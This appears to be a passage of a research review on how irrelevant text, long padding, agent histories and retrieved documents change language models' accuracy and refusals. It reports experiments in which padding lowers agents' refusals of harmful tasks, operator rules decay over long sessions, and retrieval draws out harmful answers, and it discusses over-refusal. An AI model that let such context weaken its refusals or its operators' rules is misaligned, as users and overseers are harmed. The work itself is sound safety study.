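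The number of irrelevant facts also matters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from graphs of linked quantities, adding up to 15 quantities that weren't needed for the answer. On five-step problems, going from 1 irrelevant quantity to 15 reduced the share of solutions with every step correct from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so scoring only the final answers would have missed much of the decline.

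Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, solved 36% of problems with distractors after training on clean problems, and 78% after training on problems with many distractors. It did equally well on clean problems either way. But it solved only 19% of problems with more steps than those it had trained on, even after training with distractors.

### Length without distraction

Adding irrelevant text also makes the input longer, and length alone may reduce accuracy. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that depend on two facts, for example that Ethan is in John's living room and that the room has a marble floor. When they padded the input from about 250 tokens to 3,000, the mean accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%. Accuracy fell even when the padding only repeated the two relevant paragraphs, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with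 irrelevant text.

Unexpectedly, padding from unrelated books usually did more harm than padding that resembled the relevant paragraphs. Shi and colleagues had found the reverse for single sentences: accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic. Closeness in topic does not seem to reliably predict how much a text disrupts a model.

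Levy and colleagues found that as inputs grew longer, some models increasingly replied that the text did not contain enough information, although it did. Levy and colleagues scored these replies as wrong, but on an agent's task a judge might label them as refusals. Some models also increasingly answered "false", although half the correct answers were "true". This shift in response bias resembles a change in an agent's refusal threshold.

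Long inputs can make a model worse at solving a problem even when it can find the relevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked models in separate runs to recite each problem and to solve it. When essays between the problem and the question brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Blank space in place of the essays still lowered accuracy, though generally by less. In the most extreme version, they masked the filler, so that the model's computation skipped it and only the distance between problem and question remained. Llama's accuracy on exam problems still fell from 62.8% to 41.7%.

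Added length affected larger commercial models much less. With up to 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school arithmetic. The results for small open models are therefore a poor guide to how much length alone would affect a current agent.

### Instability and worst-tail degradation

Average scores for leading models now hardly change when irrelevant text precedes a question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether answers to individual questions are equally stable. They made ten padding texts of 10,000 tokens each from pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm". Each text preceded the question as a separate user message. The pseudo-words share almost no vocabulary with the questions, so models' tendency to repeat tokens from their context, which *Llama See,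 Llama Do* (2025) calls contextual entrainment, probably can't explain the padding's whole effect.

The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with padding. The models ran with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off.

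Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly when it stands alone, and sᵢⱼ the probability after padding text j. With M texts and N questions, the average change on question i is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀.

Instability (INS) is the mean size of these changes, regardless of direction:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the mean loss on the questions with the largest losses, here the worst 10%. The invented example below has only five questions, so its tail is the single worst question.

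| Question | Correct when alone | Correct after padding | Change Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The average accuracy is 70% in both conditions, but INS is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.20, which means that accuracy on a question changed by 20 points on average. WTD is 0.40.

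INS still misses some instability because Δᵢ averages over the padding texts before the formula removes the sign. If one text makes a question easier and another makes it equally harder, the two effects cancel and the question adds nothing to INS.

### Steady averages, changed answers

The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, after subtraction of the noise floor from INS and WTD.

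| Model | Accuracy alone | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

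The pattern is clearest in GPT-4.1, whose average accuracy did not change even though the worst tenth of questions lost 19.7 points, because gains on other questions made up for the loss. Across all four benchmarks, average accuracy moved by less than three points in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The 10% of questions that gained most and the 10% that lost most accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

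Padding a question with irrelevant text can make a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. GPT-5.4 solved 22 / 2 + 9 correctly without padding, but with padding it calculated 11 + 9 as 19. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which is not a vowel, without padding, but correctly chose E with padding.

The most extreme figures need careful interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the highest INS, 13.6 points, on GPQA. Its average accuracy there rose by 8.5 points, which means much of the change was in one direction and would show up in an ordinary average. Mistral Large 3 has the highest WTD, 53.2 points, on the same benchmark, though its average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. Low values can also mislead. GPT-4.1 has an INS of 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answers only 3.8% of those questions correctly, so its accuracy has little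 room to fall.

### Which questions change

Padding affects different questions in different models. The mean correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's MMLU-Pro runs into two halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise alone does not explain the lack of correlation between models. A list of the questions that padding affects in one model would therefore be of little use for testing another.

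Questions that GPT-5.4 answered inconsistently without padding also tended to change more with padding, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.21, and inconsistency did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse. Inconsistency and change were measured on separate sets of runs. Using the same runs for both gave a correlation of 0.66, partly because chance variation in the baseline then affected both measurements. Ambiguous wording, as rated by three other models, predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

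Ten tokens of pseudo-words, only a few strings, produced measurable instability. Longer padding generally increased it, although GPT-5.5's WTD stopped rising after 100 tokens. The affected questions also changed with the padding's length. For GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those after 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those after 10,000. These comparisons probably share one set of baseline runs. If so, errors in that baseline inflate the correlations, and the real overlap may be even smaller. A test with short padding can therefore show that a model is unstable, but it can't identify which questions will fail in a long context.

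Pseudo-words are artificial padding, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages, random tokens and a history of unrelated questions and answers. All three caused instability, and the question-and-answer history, which most resembles an agent's long session, produced the highest INS.

### Reasoning effort

A little reasoning reduces the instability. Raising GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce WTD further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. For GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, an instruction to think step by step reduced INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, WTD fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, presumably because thinking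 longer seldom helps a model recall a fact.

Irrelevant text may also make models reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same mathematics problems when the context contained other material. Performance on IMOAnswerBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell by 9% to 15% in the four models tested. The effect varied by model in Zhang and colleagues' high-effort experiments, where padding reduced gpt-oss-120b's reasoning tokens by 20% but increased GPT-5.4's by 10%.

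Some evidence also links longer reasoning to worse answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted five answers to each question by length and found that, with distractors present, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark for every model tested. This does not necessarily contradict the benefit of a higher reasoning setting, because a model may write more when it is already confused. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning grew longer, so any harm from long reasoning depends on the task.

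### Later training stages

Better models are not always more stable. Zhang and colleagues tested publicly released versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, saved throughout its training. INS and WTD rose gradually during pretraining, as the model learned to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, hardly changed accuracy but substantially increased instability. The next stage, which trains the model on preferences between responses, raised both.

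Two other model families showed a similar pattern between their base and finished versions. WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma 4 12B. Part of Gemma's increase may be due to its accuracy rising from 58.5% to 78.5%, which left more correct answers to lose. These tests used 1,000 tokens of padding and one multiple-choice benchmark. They compared finished models without varying the training, so they don't establish which part of the training is responsible. Developers commonly train refusals in these later stages, so it is worth checking whether the stability of refusals changes there too.

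### From correct answers to refusals

The same calculations work for refusals if sᵢ₀ and sᵢⱼ stand for the probability of refusing request i. Suppose the five questions in the invented example are harmful requests. Padding lowers the agent's refusal rate on one request from 90% to 50%, but an experiment that reported only the average would find no effect, because the average refusal rate is 70% with or without padding.

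WTD needs separate calculations for harmful requests and their benign twins, because the dangerous direction is fewer refusals for harmful requests but more for benign ones. Comparing INS with the average change shows whether padding moves most requests the same way. If padding makes an agent more cautious in general, INS is about as large as the average change. INS is larger when padding pushes some requests towards refusal and others away from it.

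Changes in refusals are harder to interpret than changes in accuracy. Any rise in accuracy is an improvement because each exam question has a correct answer, but a rise in refusals of harmful requests may only reflect a lower threshold for refusing. The affected exam questions differ between models, and it is unknown whether the affected requests would differ as much. They might differ less if developers train refusals on similar examples, since this could give their models the same weak points.

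The benchmarks can't settle these questions. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that might trigger a provider's abuse policies, including some on biosafety and cybersecurity, where refusals are especially likely. Their grader also counted a reply without a definite answer as incorrect, so any refusal would have looked like a loss of accuracy. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite the text when the input was long. These were over-refusals, since the request was harmless, but Du and colleagues did not report how often they occurred.

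## Padding around an agent's task

In tests with exam questions, irrelevant text changes a model's answers, but measuring its effect on refusals requires harmful tasks. The main experiment that does this is still the one Hadeliya and colleagues published in December 2025. They took harmful tasks and their benign versions from AgentHarm, where agents work with simulated tools, and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, or 800,000 in one test. They tested GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Grok 4 Fast from xAI.

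### Four kinds of padding

The random padding consists of tokens drawn from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which produces a jumble of words, word fragments and symbols. Because it has no message, it comes closest to testing the effect of length alone. The fiction padding is a continuous passage from one of five genres, such as crime or romance. Comparing it with the random padding shows whether coherence matters. The encyclopaedia padding comes from Wikipedia articles on the task's category of harm and from textbooks on neighbouring subjects. A disinformation task might be padded with an article on propaganda. Comparing this padding with fiction shows the effect of the topic.

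The last kind of padding consists of other AgentHarm tasks, which give the agent competing instructions. Only this condition adds a line instructing the agent to complete the main task and ignore the rest. Hadeliya and colleagues drew the padding from both the benign and the harmful tasks in the benchmark's validation set, so it is not neutral. One example includes a request to invent an eyewitness report of animal cruelty and send it to a news channel. An agent that finds such requests next to its task has some reason to distrust the person who sent them, so a refusal in this condition isn't clearly an error.

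The padding came either between the system prompt and the task or directly after the task. Padding before the task imitates a context full of earlier work, while padding after it imitates a user who states a task and then adds a lot of material.

### Refusals beside task scores

The main refusal results are for random tokens placed after the task. The table shows these results alongside task scores, which measure how much of each task the agent completed. Each model's context window, the longest input it accepts, is in brackets.

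| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks | Score on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (1M tokens) | about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | 80% to 40% | falls to about a third |
| Grok 4 Fast (2M) | about 80% to about 10% or 40% (see below) | falls to zero | drops sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (128,000) | dips slightly, then jumps near the window's limit | falls by 10 points | rises up to 50,000 tokens, then returns to its starting level |
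| GPT-5 (400,000) | stays very high | stable to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested | low throughout, falls slightly |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate could have fallen by anywhere from 40 to 70 points, because Hadeliya and colleagues give two different figures. In their abstract, they put the rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding. In the results section, they write that it halved, which would put it at about 40%. Unless the abstract refers to a different kind of padding, one of these figures is wrong, and the rest of the paper's text doesn't show which.

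Even the smaller fall is too large to be chance. The experiment used at most 44 base tasks. If we treat the tasks as independent and the two conditions as separate samples, the standard error is about 10 points for a change from 80% to 40%, and about 8 points for GPT-4.1-nano's rise of 35 points. DeepSeek's slight dip could be chance, since a change of five points would be well within one standard error.

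Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more completed harm. If refused tasks earn nothing, the average score on harmful tasks is

(1 − R) × S,

where R is the refusal rate and S the average score on the tasks that the agent did not refuse. At 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could not complete even the benign tasks, so S was presumably close to zero and the product was too, whatever the refusal rate. An operator would still want to know that the refusals had gone, because a change that restored the agent's abilities would not necessarily restore its refusals.

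The more dangerous range for Grok is between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens of padding. Its refusals began to fall at 5,000, but its benign score didn't collapse until after 50,000, so in between it could still do the work. However, its harmful scores stayed near their unpadded level with all four kinds of padding, so there is no clear sign that it completed more of the harmful tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's results are more worrying because, up to 50,000 tokens, its refusals dipped and its scores on harmful tasks rose while its ability stayed almost intact. The effect was small, and a larger sample is needed to confirm it.

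The same formula helps explain why GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell about threefold. If the agent did the harmful tasks it accepted as well as it did the benign ones, its expected score on harmful tasks would be 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% with 200,000 tokens of padding, which is also about a threefold fall. The extra refusals alone would have reduced the score only to 48%, and the loss of ability alone to 38%. So more than half of the apparent gain in safety may come from the loss of ability. The calculation is rough because a refused task can earn partial credit and the benign score may include some refusals.

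The additional refusals also probably do not reflect better judgement. GPT-4.1-nano refused less with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its ability continued to decline. If the model were simply becoming more careful as its context grew, its refusals would probably not have fallen. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. One possibility is the tendency Levy and colleagues observed in long inputs, where models increasingly answered that information was missing.

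The agent's refusal rate on the benign twins is a better test. Raising refusals of harmful tasks from 5% to 40% increases z(H) by 1.39. If refusals of the benign twins had risen from 1% to 17.5%, z(F) would have increased by the same amount, and discrimination would not have improved. Hadeliya and colleagues chart refusals of benign tasks and mention that Grok 4 Fast refuses some of them, but they do not combine the harmful and benign refusal rates to separate threshold from discrimination.

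GPT-5 looks the most stable. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks stayed high with up to 150,000 tokens of padding. But the benign tests stopped at 10,000 tokens because of their cost, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 also began to refuse harmless tasks in longer contexts.

### Type and position

Hadeliya and colleagues compared the four kinds of padding by the agents' scores on harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by encyclopaedia text, random tokens and other tasks. The kind of padding made no consistent difference to Grok 4 Fast's scores. The scores combine refusals with the quality of the work, so GPT-4.1-nano's ranking does not show which kind of padding affects refusals most. Its low score with other tasks might reflect confusion about which task to do, or reasonable wariness of the harmful requests among those tasks. *The Illusion of Robustness* offers some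 support for confusion, since it found that a history of unrelated questions and answers disturbed exam results more than other kinds of padding did.

With random tokens, both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction then stays close to the point where the agent starts to act. This comparison has the same limit, because the scores come from harmful tasks. Putting the padding first therefore preserved more of the agents' ability to do harm. The comparison also covers only two models.

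An agent in real use would encounter both arrangements, with earlier tasks before the current request and tool outputs after it. But tool outputs arrive gradually, separated by the agent's own reasoning and actions. A single block of 200,000 tokens before the first action is a harsher and less realistic test.

### Refusals after the first tool call

Hadeliya and colleagues found that delayed refusals made up a small percentage of all refusals, but that this percentage grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They interpret this as a sign that a long context makes the agent worse at detecting harm early, so it detects the harm later instead.

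That is possible, but the share of delayed refusals can also grow for a simpler reason. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 tasks, four of them after a tool call, and padding cuts the immediate refusals from 76 to 36 but leaves the four delayed ones unchanged. The delayed share of refusals doubles from 5% to 10%, although the agent doesn't refuse late any more often. Since Grok's refusals fell by at least half, this effect could be large. Delayed refusals should therefore be counted as a fraction of all runs and compared with the number of harmful tasks the agent completed.

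A delayed refusal can still prevent most of the damage. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that an agent may run a search, which could serve a harmless purpose, and then refuse to publish the result. The tasks in this experiment also named the first tool to call, which might have encouraged agents to begin before declining.

### Weak points in the design

The tasks all came from the easiest part of AgentHarm, which gives step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool. This suits a study of padding because it reduces failures unrelated to length. But GPT-4.1-nano also refused least often on this part, so its refusal rate had more room to rise than to fall. Hadeliya and colleagues also ran that model on the other versions of the tasks and found that the scores differed mainly by a constant shift.

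The sample is too small to draw conclusions about kinds of harm. Each of its eight categories contains five or six base tasks, so a change on a single task moves a category's refusal rate by almost 20 points. Hadeliya and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose earlier for financial fraud and illegal activities than for other categories, but they found no category that was the most affected in every model.

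A less obvious weakness is that the random padding came from one fixed seed, so every model read the same text. Repeated runs measure how much the agent's behavior varies with that text, but not how much the result would change with another random text of the same length. *The Illusion of Robustness* used ten texts for this reason. A few alarming words in a single text could in principle affect every task.

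The padding lengths are not strictly comparable between models. Each model has its own tokenizer, and Hadeliya and colleagues adjusted the random text only for DeepSeek, so Grok may have received more or fewer tokens than stated. The results section also describes a run with 200,000 tokens of padding on DeepSeek, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

The refusal judges also differed. GPT-4.1-nano judged three of the models, including itself. It missed many of GPT-5's refusals, because GPT-5 often offers a harmless alternative instead of declining outright. So for GPT-5, Hadeliya and colleagues used GPT-4o with a prompt that counts such deflections as refusals. This correction was sensible, but it means that GPT-5's refusal rate uses a broader definition than the others. If padding had made Grok deflect more and decline less, its measured refusals could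 have fallen without the agent giving any more harmful help.

Finally, the models ran on outside services, mostly through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different providers. A provider may apply its own safety filter before or after the model. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of such filters from the models' own behaviour. A filter that handles long inputs differently from short ones would appear in the results as a change in the agent's refusals.

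### Long documents in chat

Chat experiments have larger samples but leave out tools. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 web texts on sensitive subjects, averaging 5,424 words, each with an instruction that could lead to an unsafe answer. All 16 models gave fewer safe answers with the text than with the instruction alone. (A separate 2024 work, also called *LongSafety*, introduced a different test, LongSafetyBench.)

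Part of this fall comes from the scoring. When there was a document, Lu and colleagues tested each case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. The right-hand column of the table shows the square of the score without a document, which is the score to expect if the document had no effect and the two answers were independent.

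| Model | Safe without document | Safe with document, both positions | Expected from the stricter rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

Two answers to the same instruction probably agree more often than independent answers would, so the scores in the right-hand column are probably too low. The observed scores are clearly lower still, so the documents must have had an effect of their own. For GPT-4o, the stricter rule could explain more than half of the fall.

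The documents deal with the same subject as the instruction and may supply material for the harmful answer, so they are not strictly padding. Lu and colleagues therefore tested 400 of the instructions on four models with the original documents, documents from other categories of harm, and random words, all of equal length. Safety was lowest with the original documents and similar with the other two kinds of text. In the two Llama 3.1 models, however, the kind of text made relatively little difference.

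Another test varied the length of the context. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, while for the Llama models it kept falling as the context grew. The shortest contexts contained the most relevant paragraphs, and longer ones added progressively less relevant ones. This suggests that subject matter, rather than length, was the main cause of the drop in the GPT-4o models. It also suggests why fiction or random text might affect refusals less than a document on the subject of the request.

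These results concern safe answers, which include harmless help as well as refusals, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models appear much steadier when a harmful request is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) studied a different problem, but as a control it placed 100 explicit harmful requests word for word inside contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The average share of safe responses from 15 models fell only from 100% to 95%. Eleven models stayed at 96% or above, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

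The average is therefore a poor guide to how an individual model will behave. The measure is also lenient. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it received the highest of five harm scores, so partial help and muddled output counted as safe. The test only loosely resembles an agent's task, because the requests were in the supplied text rather than coming directly from the user.

### Newer models and realistic histories

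No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues on models from 2026, or a version that uses real agent logs as padding. They note that a working agent's context may consist of code and tool output, which random tokens and novels do not resemble. Several studies from 2026 are similar to such an experiment in some respects.

*BLINDSPOT* tests newer models in long sessions, which average 14.7 turns. It separates correct refusals and over-refusals from runs that ended without a conclusive result, for example because a tool failed. That distinction would have helped in the padding experiment. A model can be both too compliant and too reluctant. Mistral Large 3 had an unsafe-completion rate of 58% and an over-refusal rate of 33%, compared with 2% and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in many sessions the user adapts to the agent's answers and keeps pressing for a forbidden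 action, so these sessions do not measure the effect of irrelevant text.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on whether agents follow an operator's rules. It ran 12 models through a scripted session in which an agent investigates a fault in a web application. Early on, the agent reads a policy file with eight rules. As the session lengthened from 5 to 16 turns, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, but the model still included a required incident number in every response. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

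If bans on disclosing data or contacting a client weakened in the same way, an agent might overstep its authority while otherwise appearing obedient. This is a large extrapolation from a ban on bullet points, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested it. Models have strong formatting habits and little training against bullet points, but developers train them specifically to refuse harmful requests.

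Gamage also added descriptions of 20 unneeded cloud tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. As a control, Gamage replaced them with slightly longer neutral descriptions for two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In these models, the content of the cloud tool descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the additional violations, and the added length accounted for the rest. Gamage did not run this control on the models whose compliance declined most clearly, including Mistral Large 3.

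*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the most realistic histories, testing agents that store notes from earlier harmless tasks. In one setting, an email assistant worked through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the failed energy company. Unsafe responses accumulated over time even in an agent with no memory, because the messages became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Simply comparing early and late tasks would have made the effect of these messages look like an effect of the long history.

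To avoid this, Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze the memory at several points and gave the agent the same set of requests at each one, with the memory and without it. Violations caused by memory tended to increase as the memory grew. The order of the earlier tasks mattered less than their content. The same method would suit a study of refusals, since it keeps the requests the same while the history grows.

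The measured increase needs some caution because it can only show harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted cases in which the response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and in which they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. They did not subtract cases in which memory made an unsafe response safe. The stored notes were also often relevant to the new request. An assistant that gives one patient another patient's details has used its memory wrongly, which is a different failure from changing a refusal because of text irrelevant to the task.

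## Retrieved documents

Padding adds text around a request without changing the request. A system that retrieves documents before answering usually adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. If refusals change, the cause may be the added text, the instruction or both.

### From question to prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first passes the user's question (the query) to a retriever, a search program that scores every passage in a collection by how well it matches the query. Classical retrievers such as BM25 give higher scores to passages that share words with the query, especially rare words, while vector retrievers compare numerical representations of meaning. The program then copies the best-scoring passages into a template, along with the query and an instruction to answer from the passages. The model receives the completed template as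 its prompt and writes an answer.

Retrieved passages are rarely irrelevant to the request. If someone asks how to forge a passport, the retriever will return articles on passports and forgery. It will return an unrelated document, such as a museum guide, only if the collection has nothing more relevant.

The wording of the instruction matters too. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives two templates for the same passages. One restricts the model to the passages and requires the reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. The other only calls for an answer that uses the passages. When the passages don't answer a harmful question, "I don't know" is the correct reply under the first template, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the question is harmful. The second template leaves it freer to answer from what it learned in training.

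When a model says that the retrieved documents don't contain an answer, much research on RAG treats the reply as a success because the model has not invented one. A refusal rate may include these replies along with refusals on safety grounds.

### Unsafe answers from safe passages

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the passages and 9.2% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

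Harmful material in the passages doesn't fully explain this result. 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe, and Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9% when the passages were judged safe. An and colleagues suggest that a harmless passage on a dangerous subject can prompt the model to recall harmful information from its training.

A passage that is safe on its own can also contain the answer to a harmful request. An encyclopaedia article on a historical poisoning, for example, contains facts that would be harmful in a reply to someone planning a poisoning. A safety rating of the passage alone would not detect this, so recall from training may not account for the whole 7.9%.

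In both cases, the passages were about the subject of the question. The experiment shows that relevant, mostly innocent text can weaken refusals in some models, but it did not test irrelevant text.

### Four document conditions

To separate these possibilities, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents for *RAG-Safety-Bench* themselves instead of relying on a retriever. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, then tested five open models on 346 of these questions. Each model received every question in four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject that did not contain the answer, and with random harmless articles on topics such as birds or gardening.

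The table shows how often each model's reply conveyed the specific harmful content, as a percentage of the 346 questions.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
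| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A document containing the answer made every model far more likely to give that answer. On-topic documents without the answer did not generally have this effect. The small increases for Phi-4 and Qwen are within one standard error if the conditions are treated as separate samples.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers rate the replies for harm, and counted a reply as unsafe if at least two flagged it. Every model again gave the most unsafe replies when its context contained the answer and the fewest when it contained random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe replies about as often as without documents or less often, Phi-4 slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. Qwen's accuracy hardly rose, perhaps because its replies can be harmful without containing the specific answer in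 the source article.

In one example, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given on-topic documents, it replied that they did not contain the details but listed steps anyway. Given random documents, it replied only that they did not contain the information.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone does not drive unsafe behaviour in RAG systems, but their random documents were not very long. In the example they publish, the three on-topic articles total about 34,000 characters, while the three random ones total about 8,300 (perhaps 2,000 tokens), and one of those has only 32 characters. The random text is far shorter than the bulk padding that changed agents' refusals, so the experiment can't rule out an effect at greater lengths.

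The instruction also changed with the documents. Models without documents were told to answer only from their own knowledge, and models in the other three conditions were told to answer only from the documents. A model given random documents could not follow this instruction and still give the harmful answer. The low figures in the right-hand column may therefore result more from models following the instruction than from caution about harm.

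### Refusals for lack of information

The reasons the models gave for refusing support this reading. Of the 6,920 replies from all models and conditions, Indira Saravanan and Fraser examined 4,065 that an initial check had labelled as refusals. They used a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the reason for each as safety, insufficient information or other. They chart the results by model and condition without giving the counts, but report that refusals for insufficient information generally increased with on-topic documents and again with random ones.

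Phi-4 gave both kinds of refusal to the same question, which was about a particular book's method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it declined because the subject was dangerous and suggested contacting the authorities about any safety concerns. With random documents, it replied that the texts were about gardening and did not mention the book. Neither reply helped the user cause harm, but only the first shows that the model detected the danger.

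A model that refuses only because it lacks information will stop refusing once it has that information. Phi-4 gave the harmful content in 3.2% of cases with random documents and in 41.0% when a document contained it. An operator who tested the system with a poor retriever might think it safe, then make it much less safe by improving the search. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore consider safety training better tested when a document contains the answer, because a model that refuses then already has the information.

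The counts of the two kinds of refusal are approximate. On 100 replies, two human annotators agreed with the judge model 84% and 85% of the time. In almost all the disagreements, the humans thought the reply was not a refusal. For example, a model might apologise for having no relevant documents and then answer from general knowledge. The judge labelled such replies as refusals for lack of information, so it probably overstated how often the models withheld an answer for that reason. Some replies gave both reasons. One from Gemma, which said that the documents lacked the information and that discussing the subject was unethical, was classified as "other".

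The benchmark doesn't pair its harmful questions with matched harmless ones. Its harmless questions come from an unrelated set and test only whether the models can use documents. All five models answered at least 82% of them correctly when the answer was in the context. Matched questions would show how often the models also say "not in the documents" when a question is harmless. If they said it equally often for harmful and harmless questions, the extra refusals with random documents would not be a response to harm.

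### Where the two studies differ

| | An and colleagues | Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
|---|---|---|
| Models | eleven, from 2024 or earlier | five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Harmful questions | 5,592 | 346, each answerable from a known article |
| Documents | five passages chosen by a retriever | one to three articles chosen in advance |
| Answer in the documents | not controlled | fixed by condition |
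| Random documents | no | yes |

Both studies found that retrieval can make a model less safe, and that models differ greatly. Both also found that a model that is safe without documents tends to be safe with them. Qwen was an exception, ranking third of the five models in safety without documents but last with on-topic or answer-bearing documents.

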